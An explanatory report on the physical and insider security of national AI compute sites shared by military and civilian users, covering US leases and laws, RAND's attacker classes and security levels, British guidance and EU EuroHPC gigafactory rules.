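# Physical and Insider Security at National AI Compute Sites Shared by Military and Civilian Users

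## What a dual-use national compute site is and what needs protecting

A dual-use compute site is a computing facility that is on public land, or that a government runs or funds, and that serves (or may come to serve) both civilians and a military or intelligence service. Governments have owned large scientific computers for decades. The newest ones contain chips that can train and run large AI models, and private companies have begun to put their own models and money into government sites. Physical security means controlling who and what enters the building and what comes out. Insider security means limiting the damage that people with a legitimate reason to be there can do.

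Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California is an example. Its $600 million supercomputer El Capitan runs classified simulations of the US nuclear stockpile, while a smaller machine called Tuolumne does unclassified science. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) places both in the same large data center, and ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* describes them as next to each other. LLNL puts El Capitan at 2.79 exaflops (2.79 quintillion calculations a second) and Tuolumne at 288 petaflops, roughly a tenth of that. LLNL also sells time on some of its systems to outside collaborators, and its *Livermore Computing* advertises machines for "multiple missions and security levels". Neither machine is solely for AI, though officials expect both to use it heavily. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD,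 said at the dedication that such machines and AI training clusters use "basically the same building blocks".

A machine can also move from civilian to classified work. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, spent its first year on work such as materials science, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid. In 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network. By that August it was running OpenAI's reasoning models for researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees them. This put a private company's models on a classified government network, so a theft there would hurt both the company and the government.

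### Four kinds of site

Livermore and Los Alamos staff operate government laboratory supercomputers, but the federal government owns the machines and decides who uses them. NNSA (2026) plans two more for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, and expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a program to join its laboratories' computers into one AI platform. The platform is to span open, restricted and classified work and train models of up to a trillion parameters, according to the department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

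In one arrangement, the government leases federal or military land to a company, which finances, builds and operates a data center there. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names two such projects, at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, though as of March 2026 the Army had chosen the companies only conditionally. Both would be commercial data centers, but the Army is to receive a dedicated share of the computing power for weapons systems and decision-making (The Washington Times, 2026). More sites may follow. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that NNSA has picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at its Savannah River complex in South Carolina, and Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) lists nine further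 bases that the Army offered in November.

Publicly funded research clusters exist mainly for universities. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation launched a center to widen researchers' access to computing power for AI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Such a cluster counts as dual-use if its funder could assign time on it to defense users, even if it never runs a military job. Its ordinary users (students, visiting scholars, collaborators abroad) are probably the hardest of any to screen.

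A government region is a part of a commercial cloud that the company reserves for government customers. The Pentagon grades these regions by "impact level". In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud environment for secret nuclear weapons data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). A month later, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside high-security data centers for US intelligence and defense customers (Constantin, 2026).

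Some plans fit two of these descriptions. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, envisions a center with 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) and expects private investors to pay for most of it. For security, who guards the gate and who employs the system administrators matter more than which description a site fits. The laboratory at Livermore does both. At Fort Bliss, the Army would presumably control the base while a company's employees held the administrator accounts, and neither would automatically be bound by the other's background checks.

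### What an attacker could want

A shared site holds at least six things worth attacking:

- Weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, fill terabytes.
- Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are whole software pipelines, but many fit into a few sentences.
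- Training data. The think tank RAND (2024) cites a rumor of more than ten terabytes for OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers scrape or buy much of this material, so a thief could often get it elsewhere. Government measurements may exist nowhere else.
- Classified inputs, meaning the documents, weapons codes and questions that government users feed into a machine. These range from a single number to an archive.
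- The integrity of the run. Somebody who corrupts the data or the code may leave the developer with a model that misbehaves in ways nobody has noticed.
- The availability of the run. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months of computation, and an attacker can interrupt it through the power supply or the cooling as well as through the network.

Only the weights and the bulk data are easier to protect because of their size. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize or recite terabytes, and because a transfer that large is harder to hide. The second reason applies more to network transfers than to physical theft. A pocket-sized solid-state drive can hold a few terabytes, so the advantage disappears if somebody can carry storage out of the building.

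Insights have no such protection. RAND noted in 2024 that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended that work from weights to know-how. Experts consulted for the paper said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer (the design behind most current language models) could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The losses could be large, because between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

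Whether the theft of model weights or of a training method does more harm depends on the thief. Anyone with enough chips can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen training method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a rival that has them can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that an organization might reasonably protect its weights more heavily than insights such as training methods, if it judges the weights the more likely target.

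Classified inputs vary in size, so limits on outgoing traffic can help protect only some of them. A full set of simulation results may be as large as a model's weight file, but a weapons physicist can memorize a single design dimension and walk out with it. Sabotage can affect assets of any size because nothing has to leave the site. IAPS names sabotage alongside theft as a likely aim of states such as China and Russia. A company that rents space beside a weapons program may therefore lose its training run to an attack aimed at the program, a risk that a purely commercial data center mostly avoids.

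### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report also provides the usual scale for rating attackers. It sorts operations, not organizations, into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. Its figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
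| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has real access and far fewer resources |
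| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including spies and specialists in physical entry | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

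Each class has a security level with the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading states. RAND describes an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". It assumes an OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, and estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

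These levels rest on expert judgment more than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats, and asked experts to score how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. It then placed each defense in the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and ordinary hacking. They differed much more over OC4 and OC5, and over physical entry, supply chains and human intelligence, which are the main worries for anyone planning a national site. RAND also warns that price estimates can understate what states can do, because a state reuses tools it has already paid for.

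Another limit is that RAND graded defenses only against the theft of weights and set aside integrity and availability, so a site could meet SL4 and still be easy to sabotage.

The scale is still in use in 2026. In March, the non-profit SL5 Task Force issued a draft SL5 standard, named after the scale's top level. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions and added six methods of attack specific to insights.

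RAND places insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has little money but a great deal of access, in OC3 with criminal gangs because robust defense against either costs about the same. OC3 does not cover an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted, since that person has OC4 or OC5 resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such operatives to remain hard to detect even at the fourth level, where the main protection is that any one person can reach only one compartment of the secrets. At the fifth level, they add government-style clearances, which they call a more direct but still imperfect defense.

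### Classification, clearance and the kinds of insider

Dual-use sites inherit government rules for trusted people that long predate AI. The United States classifies information by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which is why NNSA describes its new cloud environment as "Secret/Restricted Data".

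A clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The person must also need the particular information for their work, a requirement called need-to-know, so a Top Secret clearance does not entitle a weapons physicist to browse intelligence reports. Compartments formalize this requirement. Each has its own list of authorized people, and no one else may see its contents, whatever their clearance.

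Buildings and computers go through a comparable process called accreditation, in which an authority formally finds that a facility or system meets its security standard and may operate. Accreditation covers a room or system as the inspectors found it, so a major change can require a new review, which is awkward for a data center that replaces its chips every few years. For the most closely held US intelligence, the accredited space is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be anything from one room to a whole building. CoreWeave and Leidos plan to put their cloud in SCIF-accredited data centers.

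Insiders cause harm in different ways. A malicious insider does so deliberately, by selling secrets, taking revenge on an employer, or joining in order to steal. A coerced insider acts under pressure, such as blackmail or a threat to relatives abroad, and may have been honest when investigators cleared them. A careless insider unintentionally gives material away in a conference talk or a conversation with friends. RAND's list of human-intelligence attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing candidates in jobs. The experts in the 2026 study consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat to insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out careless talk as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

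These differences matter for choosing controls. A background investigation can turn up debts or a false résumé, but it can't show whether someone will threaten the employee three years later. Monitoring for suspicious behavior is unlikely to detect an employee who doesn't suspect they are being used. Training helps with careless employees, and so does limiting what they know. Carelessness is probably harder to manage at shared sites, where cleared staff may eat lunch with colleagues who work only on the open machine and hold no clearance.

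## Which security rules bind American sites

The security requirements for an American computer depend on whose information it holds and on what its operator has agreed to in a contract or lease. No American law sets them based on the computer's size or its use in training powerful AI models. When Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network in 2025, the same hardware became subject to a different set of rules.

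The main statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It covers systems that a federal agency uses or operates, and those that a contractor or another organization operates on an agency's behalf. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards for most of these systems. The exception is national security systems, which include any system that does intelligence work, commands military forces, forms part of a weapon or holds classified information. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, repeats the statutory rule that NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials with authority over those systems expressly approve. FISMA does not cover a company that trains its own model for its own customers, even on government land.

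### Classified and unclassified laboratory machines

El Capitan counts as a national security system because it processes classified weapons data. An interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, sets the minimum controls for such machines. The Department of Energy adds its own security orders, which cover guards and barriers, the handling of classified material and the investigation of staff. Most people at the national laboratories work for the company or university that runs the laboratory under contract. The department writes its orders into that contract, so employees such as system administrators at Livermore have to follow them.

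Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, is classified under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment someone produces it, without any official decision. No similar rule covers AI models as such. Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a developer's weights are private property. But if laboratory staff fine-tuned a company's model on weapons data, the new weights would presumably need the same protection as the data.

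El Capitan's unclassified neighbor, Tuolumne, comes under the ordinary FISMA rules. An agency rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings determines the system's baseline of controls from NIST's general catalog, Special Publication 800-53. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk and authorizes the system to run. The catalog includes families of controls on physical access, personnel and suppliers, so an unclassified supercomputer still needs locked doors and some screening of its administrators. But an open-science machine's rating will probably be modest, since most of its data would do little harm if it leaked.

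Requirements under both sets of rules depend on the information being protected, whereas RAND's security levels are based on the attacker's capability, so a "high" rating under FISMA doesn't correspond to SL4 or any other RAND level. A foreign state could consider a model worth a top-priority operation even while American law treats its weights as unclassified commercial data that no agency owns.

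### The Oak Ridge lease terms

On leased federal land, most security obligations for a commercial tenant have to come from the lease. Detailed terms exist for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered companies about 245 acres for AI data centers and power plants. Site Area A, 95 acres just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was for data centers only. In the October 2025 version, the department described Site Area A as having "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". It lies outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it, but there are restricted areas and patrol roads to the west.

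That description concerns the empty land, but a finished data center would have had security obligations. The tenant would have had to meet the department's security requirements during construction, put up a fence if the government thought one necessary, and avoid any structure or activity that harmed the security of the wider site. Each bidder also had to submit a plan to address cyber, physical, supply chain and other security risks. The department expected to refine the plan with the winner "based on existing standards" and to review security throughout the lease. It could demand changes, or end the lease if a serious risk remained.

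This would have given the government a lot of power over the tenant. It is harder to tell how much protection it would have produced, because the clause on the security plan specifies neither a standard nor a class of attacker. Security also carried little weight in the choice of tenant. The department judged bids on five factors and ranked financial capability and the return to the government highest. The security plan was one of 17 elements in the "project plan" factor, which tied for last with the project description.

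The department treated the whole arrangement as a real estate transaction, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, did not apply. The lease would not have included the security clauses that normally come with a government purchase. However, the department also invited bidders to offer it computing time, and it sought projects that could meet the laboratory's own computing needs from as early as October 2028. It could have accepted the computing time as rent or contracted for it separately. In either case, FISMA would presumably have applied only to the part of the data center that provided a service on the department's behalf.

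The landlord's right of entry could worry an AI developer, because government employees and agents could enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. A company guarding valuable weights would need to settle in advance how far into the building they could go and who would accompany them.

### Screening tenants for foreign links

The Oak Ridge request was much more specific about who could be a tenant. Bidders had to be US-organized companies with a place of business in the country and majority domestic ownership and control. No participant could be an "entity of concern", a term from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It covers organizations and people on any of these lists:

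- the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies
- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it
- a list under the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act

It also covers anyone whom the secretary of energy identifies as an unmanageable threat to national security or to American intellectual property. The statutory ban, as the request describes it, mainly restricts who may receive department money or work on certain programs. The request applied the ban to a land deal by requiring bidders to certify that no project participant was such an entity.

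Bidders also had to disclose the foreign connections of every participant and report changes within 15 business days. Universities had fewer questions to answer, and national laboratories and domestic government bodies had none. The department would check for undue foreign influence before choosing a tenant and throughout the lease. It could exclude a person or company from the project or terminate the lease, and nobody could appeal its decision.

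Depending on the negotiations, the department could add further clauses that would have required the tenant to give advance notice of new directors and their citizenship. The tenant would also have had to report certain investments, debts, joint ventures and technology licenses involving a "foreign country of concern". It would have had to give notice of some equipment changes, including drones from such a country, devices with source code from there, and equipment from there that would connect to the internet. It would also have had to give notice if an entity from such a country would have physical or remote access to any equipment after delivery. That clause may be the most useful for protecting a training run, since a supplier with remote access to a cooling controller could interrupt the run without touching the AI chips.

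These provisions deal mostly with owners, lenders and suppliers. They would do much less to stop an American technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The department could exclude individuals, but the screening provisions do not require a clearance or a background investigation for people who would work in the building.

### The leases now under negotiation

The Oak Ridge proposals did not reach the lease stage. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was turning them down for the time being to concentrate on completing leases at two former uranium enrichment plants, Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky. The Oak Ridge terms therefore show what the department was prepared to ask for in 2025, and the terms at the other sites may differ.

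At least one other federal site, Portsmouth, probably allows a foreign-controlled tenant. In a fact sheet on the site, the Department of Energy (2026) describes leasing the land to an entity affiliated with SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. The wider deal includes $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas-fired power. The Oak Ridge solicitation required majority American ownership, so a company under SoftBank's control would not have been eligible there. Japan is a close ally, and the government may have screened the Portsmouth deal in other ways, but the ownership requirement evidently does not apply to all federal land.

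The security rules for a data center can depend as much on whose land it stands on as on who owns it. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts planned for the Portsmouth campus, under a 20-year arrangement in which SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found it unclear whether the data centers would stand on federal land, at least at first. SB Energy's permit applications identify just over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant. The security conditions in a federal lease would not automatically apply to a building on that private land, even if it held the same company's model weights as a building on federal land.

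The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) raises the possibility of dedicated support at Portsmouth for research on subjects including national security. If that happened, federal rules would apply to the systems doing that research, while security for OpenAI's commercial systems would still depend on the lease and the company's policies.

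The Department of Energy has selected the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, and *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected completion date. Lease terms agreed now may therefore have to protect chips and models that nobody has designed yet. A right to revise the security plan later, as in the Oak Ridge request, is probably more useful than a long list of today's controls.

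Savannah River is at an earlier stage. Amentum has been negotiating a phased lease there since July 2026 for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation. Any agreement still depends on safety and security evaluations, among other approvals, according to NNSA (2026). Those evaluations have to cover the site's existing operations as well as the tenant, because Savannah River still processes tritium for nuclear warheads and a large private construction site would bring many new workers and vehicles close to that work.

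The Army uses a different legal instrument, the "enhanced use lease." According to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), these leases can run for up to 50 years, and examples include Fort Bliss and Dugway. The law firm notes that the government may keep inspection rights on federal land and that projects must often follow federal security requirements during construction and operation. A site's obligations therefore depend largely on its agreement.

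If the Army uses its share of the computing power at Fort Bliss and Dugway for weapons systems or command decisions, those machines will be national security systems and subject to the rules for such systems. The commercial machines, which make up most of each site, will not be. The Air Force has likewise said that data centers on its land will mainly serve commercial customers. A base perimeter may keep strangers out better than an ordinary business park would, but it does not protect against a company employee who already has a badge and an administrator account.

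### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The Genesis Mission brings outside companies and universities onto the government's own computers. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched the mission that November, requires the secretary of energy to run the mission's computing platform in a way that meets "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards". The order relies on existing rules and creates no new technical standard, so FISMA would still cover a public climate dataset on the platform, and the rules for national security systems would still cover a weapons code.

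The order sets more requirements for users. The secretary must introduce "uniform and stringent" data access processes and cybersecurity standards for collaborators outside the federal government, including measures to make them comply with classification, privacy and export control rules. The secretary must also establish procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators who want access.

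A single vetting process seems unlikely to be both uniform and the highest available, because the order expects student researchers to use the platform and also brings in national security sites. Requiring a clearance would exclude most students and foreign collaborators, while an identity check and an export control review would fall well short of what a weapons laboratory already requires. Since the platform is to span open, restricted and classified work, the department will probably vet people differently for each.

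The order gave the secretary until late March 2026 to produce a plan, with "risk-based cybersecurity measures", for bringing in datasets from universities, companies and other agencies. It set a target of late August for demonstrating a first working version of the platform. It set no date for the collaborator standards or the vetting procedures, so the department could meet the August target before finishing either. The secretary must also report to the president every year, starting in November 2026, on subjects that include the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but security is not on the list.

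### The gap in data center standards

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, mainly to serve military and intelligence users. A year later, NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft as Special Publication 800-239.

Guo and Tomlinson cover only what they call the computing environment. They divide it into four zones, for computation, data storage, outside access and management, and compare each with its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer. NIST already has security guidance for supercomputers (Special Publications 800-223 and 800-234), so the comparison shows where that guidance falls short for AI data centers. For example, the access zone of an AI data center handles far more than a supercomputer's does. The data center's storage may also exchange data with outside systems while a model is answering questions,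 as when the model looks up a company's documents before replying.

The draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson leave these to a "correlative initiative". The experts in RAND's study disagreed most about physical entry, supply chains and human intelligence, all of which the draft excludes. The most finished part of the federal work therefore covers the part of the problem that specialists already understood best.

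Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. A lease that required only that the tenant follow NIST's AI data center guidance would leave out guards, cooling controls and background checks, and the person signing it might not notice.

Public comment on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. The draft offers a threat analysis and basic recommendations, which Guo and Tomlinson intend as the groundwork for later guidelines. Those guidelines would bind private companies only through a contract or lease. In the meantime, agencies have the general NIST catalog, which includes controls on physical access, staff and suppliers. But there is still no official standard for protecting a whole AI data center, including its model weights, against a hostile state, so a government landlord has none to put into a lease.

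### What Congress has added

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to address physical and digital security together. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025 according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a security framework for the AI technologies the department acquires. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) quotes the instruction to develop "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices". The Pentagon must weigh each requirement's cost against its benefit, and the act encourages it to work with companies and universities.

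The framework is meant to become binding through contracts. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the Pentagon must write it into its acquisition rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the program that assesses whether defense contractors protect sensitive data. It would then apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. Because hosting is included, the operator of a shared data center could be covered even if it has never built a model.

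A separate provision, section 1512, requires a department-wide policy on AI security and governance. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives a 180-day deadline, which fell in mid-June 2026, and lists workforce training and protection against AI-specific threats among the policy's contents. Section 1531 of the act also addresses data centers on military installations, but it concerns their energy and usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

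Draft text from the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 act proposed a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program could help operators of shared sites learn from one another's breaches if it covered commercial hosts. The draft also proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which could leave less time for security reviews.

Section 1513 may prove to be the strongest of these measures, but it covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. At Fort Bliss, it could apply to the machines that serve the Army but not to a commercial training run in the next hall. That run would get the same protection only if the lease required it or the operator chose to secure the whole building to the Army's standard.

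## Which security rules bind British and European sites

American rules mostly depend on the information and the contract, while the published British and European rules for public AI supercomputers depend more on who is asking for computing time. Britain is also preparing legal duties for data centers above a certain size, whatever information they hold.

### Who may use Britain's AI Research Resource

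The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and companies. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Dawn, also at Cambridge, has been part of AIRR too. According to Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, projects on Dawn must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country.

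UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, awards the time. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes, which it measures in GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour):

- Gateway, up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, for researchers from universities, companies and other UK organizations
- Rapid Access, up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months, for small and medium-sized UK organizations
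- AI Open Access, between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months, for work in the government's priority areas for AI in science

The largest of these awards would occupy about 320 GPUs for six months. That is far too little for a frontier training run, so users are unlikely to produce frontier weights on Isambard-AI through these routes. They could still bring valuable weights to the machine to fine-tune or study them.

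The published checks on users start with their employer. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, requires a project leader to have a substantial link to an eligible organization, such as a contract that outlasts the project. The application must name everyone who will use the machine and includes a section on "trusted research and innovation", UKRI's term for protecting international collaborations from theft and misuse. Assessors do not score that section, though UKRI could presumably still reject an applicant because of it. The call's guidance does not mention clearances, nationality rules or background checks.

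Applicants also review one another's proposals, up to five each. Allocating scarce computing time this way takes few resources, but a company with a valuable training idea might have to describe it to competitors. Confidentiality rules for reviewers could reduce that risk but not remove it.

All of this concerns users. System administrators are a more serious insider risk because they can typically reach every user's files, but the call's guidance does not cover how the university screens them.

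The guidance neither invites nor excludes defense and intelligence bodies. Public sector organizations could apply, and the priority areas, which include fusion, materials and medical research, are civilian, though some have military uses. UKRI and the government's science ministry can also pause any user's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". A defense emergency would seem to qualify, and this power is enough to make Isambard-AI a dual-use site.

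### What Britain asks of data center owners

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, advises British organizations on physical and personnel security. Its advice to data center owners is not binding, although a customer could write it into a contract. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends different approaches to break-ins and to spying.

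The owner should deter forcible attackers, detect them early and delay them until help arrives. Delay matters less against a spy, who wants to get in and out unnoticed. NPSA recommends countering spies with barriers, access controls and detection as close to the asset as possible. This also helps against insiders, who are already past the fence. An AI developer would want both kinds of protection, because a saboteur may not care about being noticed, while somebody copying weights probably does. Organizations that hold classified government data under threat from espionage should follow a fuller procedure, which NPSA shares only through its advisers and a restricted website.

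The guidance also covers several weak points particular to data centers:

- Ducts and vents. Owners should put grills or cages over any that a person could crawl through, and mesh over smaller ones that somebody could use to pass material out of a secure area. A storage drive full of weights would fit through a small duct.
- Cable pits. Covers should be locked, monitored and out of the way.
- Meet-me rooms, where the site's network connects to those of telecommunications companies. NPSA treats them as part of the site's boundary even though the customer does not control them, and warns that data passing between networks there may be unencrypted.
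- Building management systems, which usually control the cooling. Owners should know whether these connect to customers' networks, run them from a secure area and have them tested for vulnerabilities.

The advice is practical, but it does not specify how much security is enough. A company that owns its facility decides through a risk assessment, while other operators should "meet customer expectations". A developer that wants protection against a hostile state therefore has to ask for it. NPSA also advises operators to give prospective customers security details under a non-disclosure agreement and to keep sensitive designs off public planning websites. Sites therefore deliberately leave many of their security measures unpublished.

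In 2024, the UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, giving them the same status as water and energy. The designation did not set a security standard, and the government acknowledged in a policy paper on later legislation that there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to fill that gap. It would make data centers an essential service, require operators to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" against risks, and have the communications regulator Ofcom handle day-to-day regulation. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the duties would apply from 1 megawatt of computing load, or from 10 megawatts if the data center supports only its owner's business. Isambard-AI serves outside users, so the lower threshold would seem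 to apply, if the bill covers research machines like it.

Under the bill, operators would have to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data centre investment in the UK* (2026). They would also have to tell affected customers promptly, which could give an AI developer time to stop a training run or check its weights. The bill had not become law by July 2026. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expected it to pass later in the year, with the duties starting only after further regulations and codes of practice.

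### Defense work on EuroHPC supercomputers

The EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). In April, EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 12 supercomputers and 19 AI factories, centers that combine AI computing with support for researchers and companies.

EuroHPC's founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), stated that use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications". It also included an exception that requires EuroHPC's executive director to grant direct access, if the EU asks, in cases the EU considers essential for its security and defense.

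In July 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) sought to allow "civilian and security applications" generally. National governments chose vaguer wording. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January 20, drops the civilian focus from the rule on use without mentioning security or defense in its place, and opens the machines to "users from the public and private sectors". The governments also removed defense from the Commission's list of industries that need large computers, but the final text includes "security-use needs" among those that EuroHPC technology should serve.

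The regulation no longer steers the machines toward civilian work, but it also gives armed forces no general right to use them. Except on machines meant for industry, the main uses must still be publicly funded research and innovation, public sector applications, and innovation by smaller companies. A defense ministry's project could probably count as a public sector application.

Other rules may be stricter. Research under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, must have an exclusively civil focus. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) introduced an exception for some support to young companies. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, time on EuroHPC systems is also subject to EuroHPC's own access policy, which can be narrower than the regulation.

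Under the 2021 regulation, users of the EU's share of computing time must live, be established or be located in a member state or an associated country. The regulation sets no nationality requirement for this share, so any researcher at a German university could qualify. EuroHPC's governing board, which represents the EU and the participating countries, can admit users from elsewhere in justified cases. Participating countries allocate the rest of the time, which is at least half on the largest machines, so access also depends on national practice.

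The governing board sets the access conditions and monitors who receives the EU's computing time. Each host must ensure the security of its supercomputer and protect personal data and trade secrets. It must also submit an annual audit report, but the regulation's audit requirements cover operating costs and hours of use, so a host could meet them while one of its administrators was copying users' files. The regulation's preamble recommends separating EuroHPC machines from the host's other computers, physically where possible, but the purpose is to verify running costs.

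### The security terms for gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are much closer to the scale of a frontier training run. According to a note on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), each gigafactory would have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory, and would cost €3 billion to €5 billion. The EU will pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. A consortium, which can include private companies, will pay the rest and run the site.

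The preamble to the December 2025 law from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union describes gigafactories as future "key infrastructure" for AI in defense technologies. The preamble creates no obligations, but the law also changes the Digital Europe Programme, a major source of EuroHPC's money. The text in the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025) lets the program support projects with both civilian and military uses. For justified security reasons, the program can exclude foreign-controlled companies from these projects and from the computing capacity the projects fund.

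The 2026 amendment from the Council of the European Union adds security terms for the gigafactories themselves:

- Every site must be in a member state, and the organization that signs for the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control.
- The EU must restrict or exclude consortium members from non-participating countries if their involvement would harm its security or strategic interests. Companies from countries that sign a cooperation agreement with the EU are exempt in principle.
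- Suppliers must meet the same eligibility conditions. If a technology supplier joins the consortium, the hosting agreement must include stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.
- A body representing the Commission and the funding countries must approve some decisions in advance. These include a change of ultimate control, the relocation of "critical assets" outside the EU, and access for non-EU organizations that might raise security concerns.

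The amendment does not define critical assets. It lists their relocation alongside changes of ownership and major financial restructuring, so the drafters probably had equipment in mind more than model weights.

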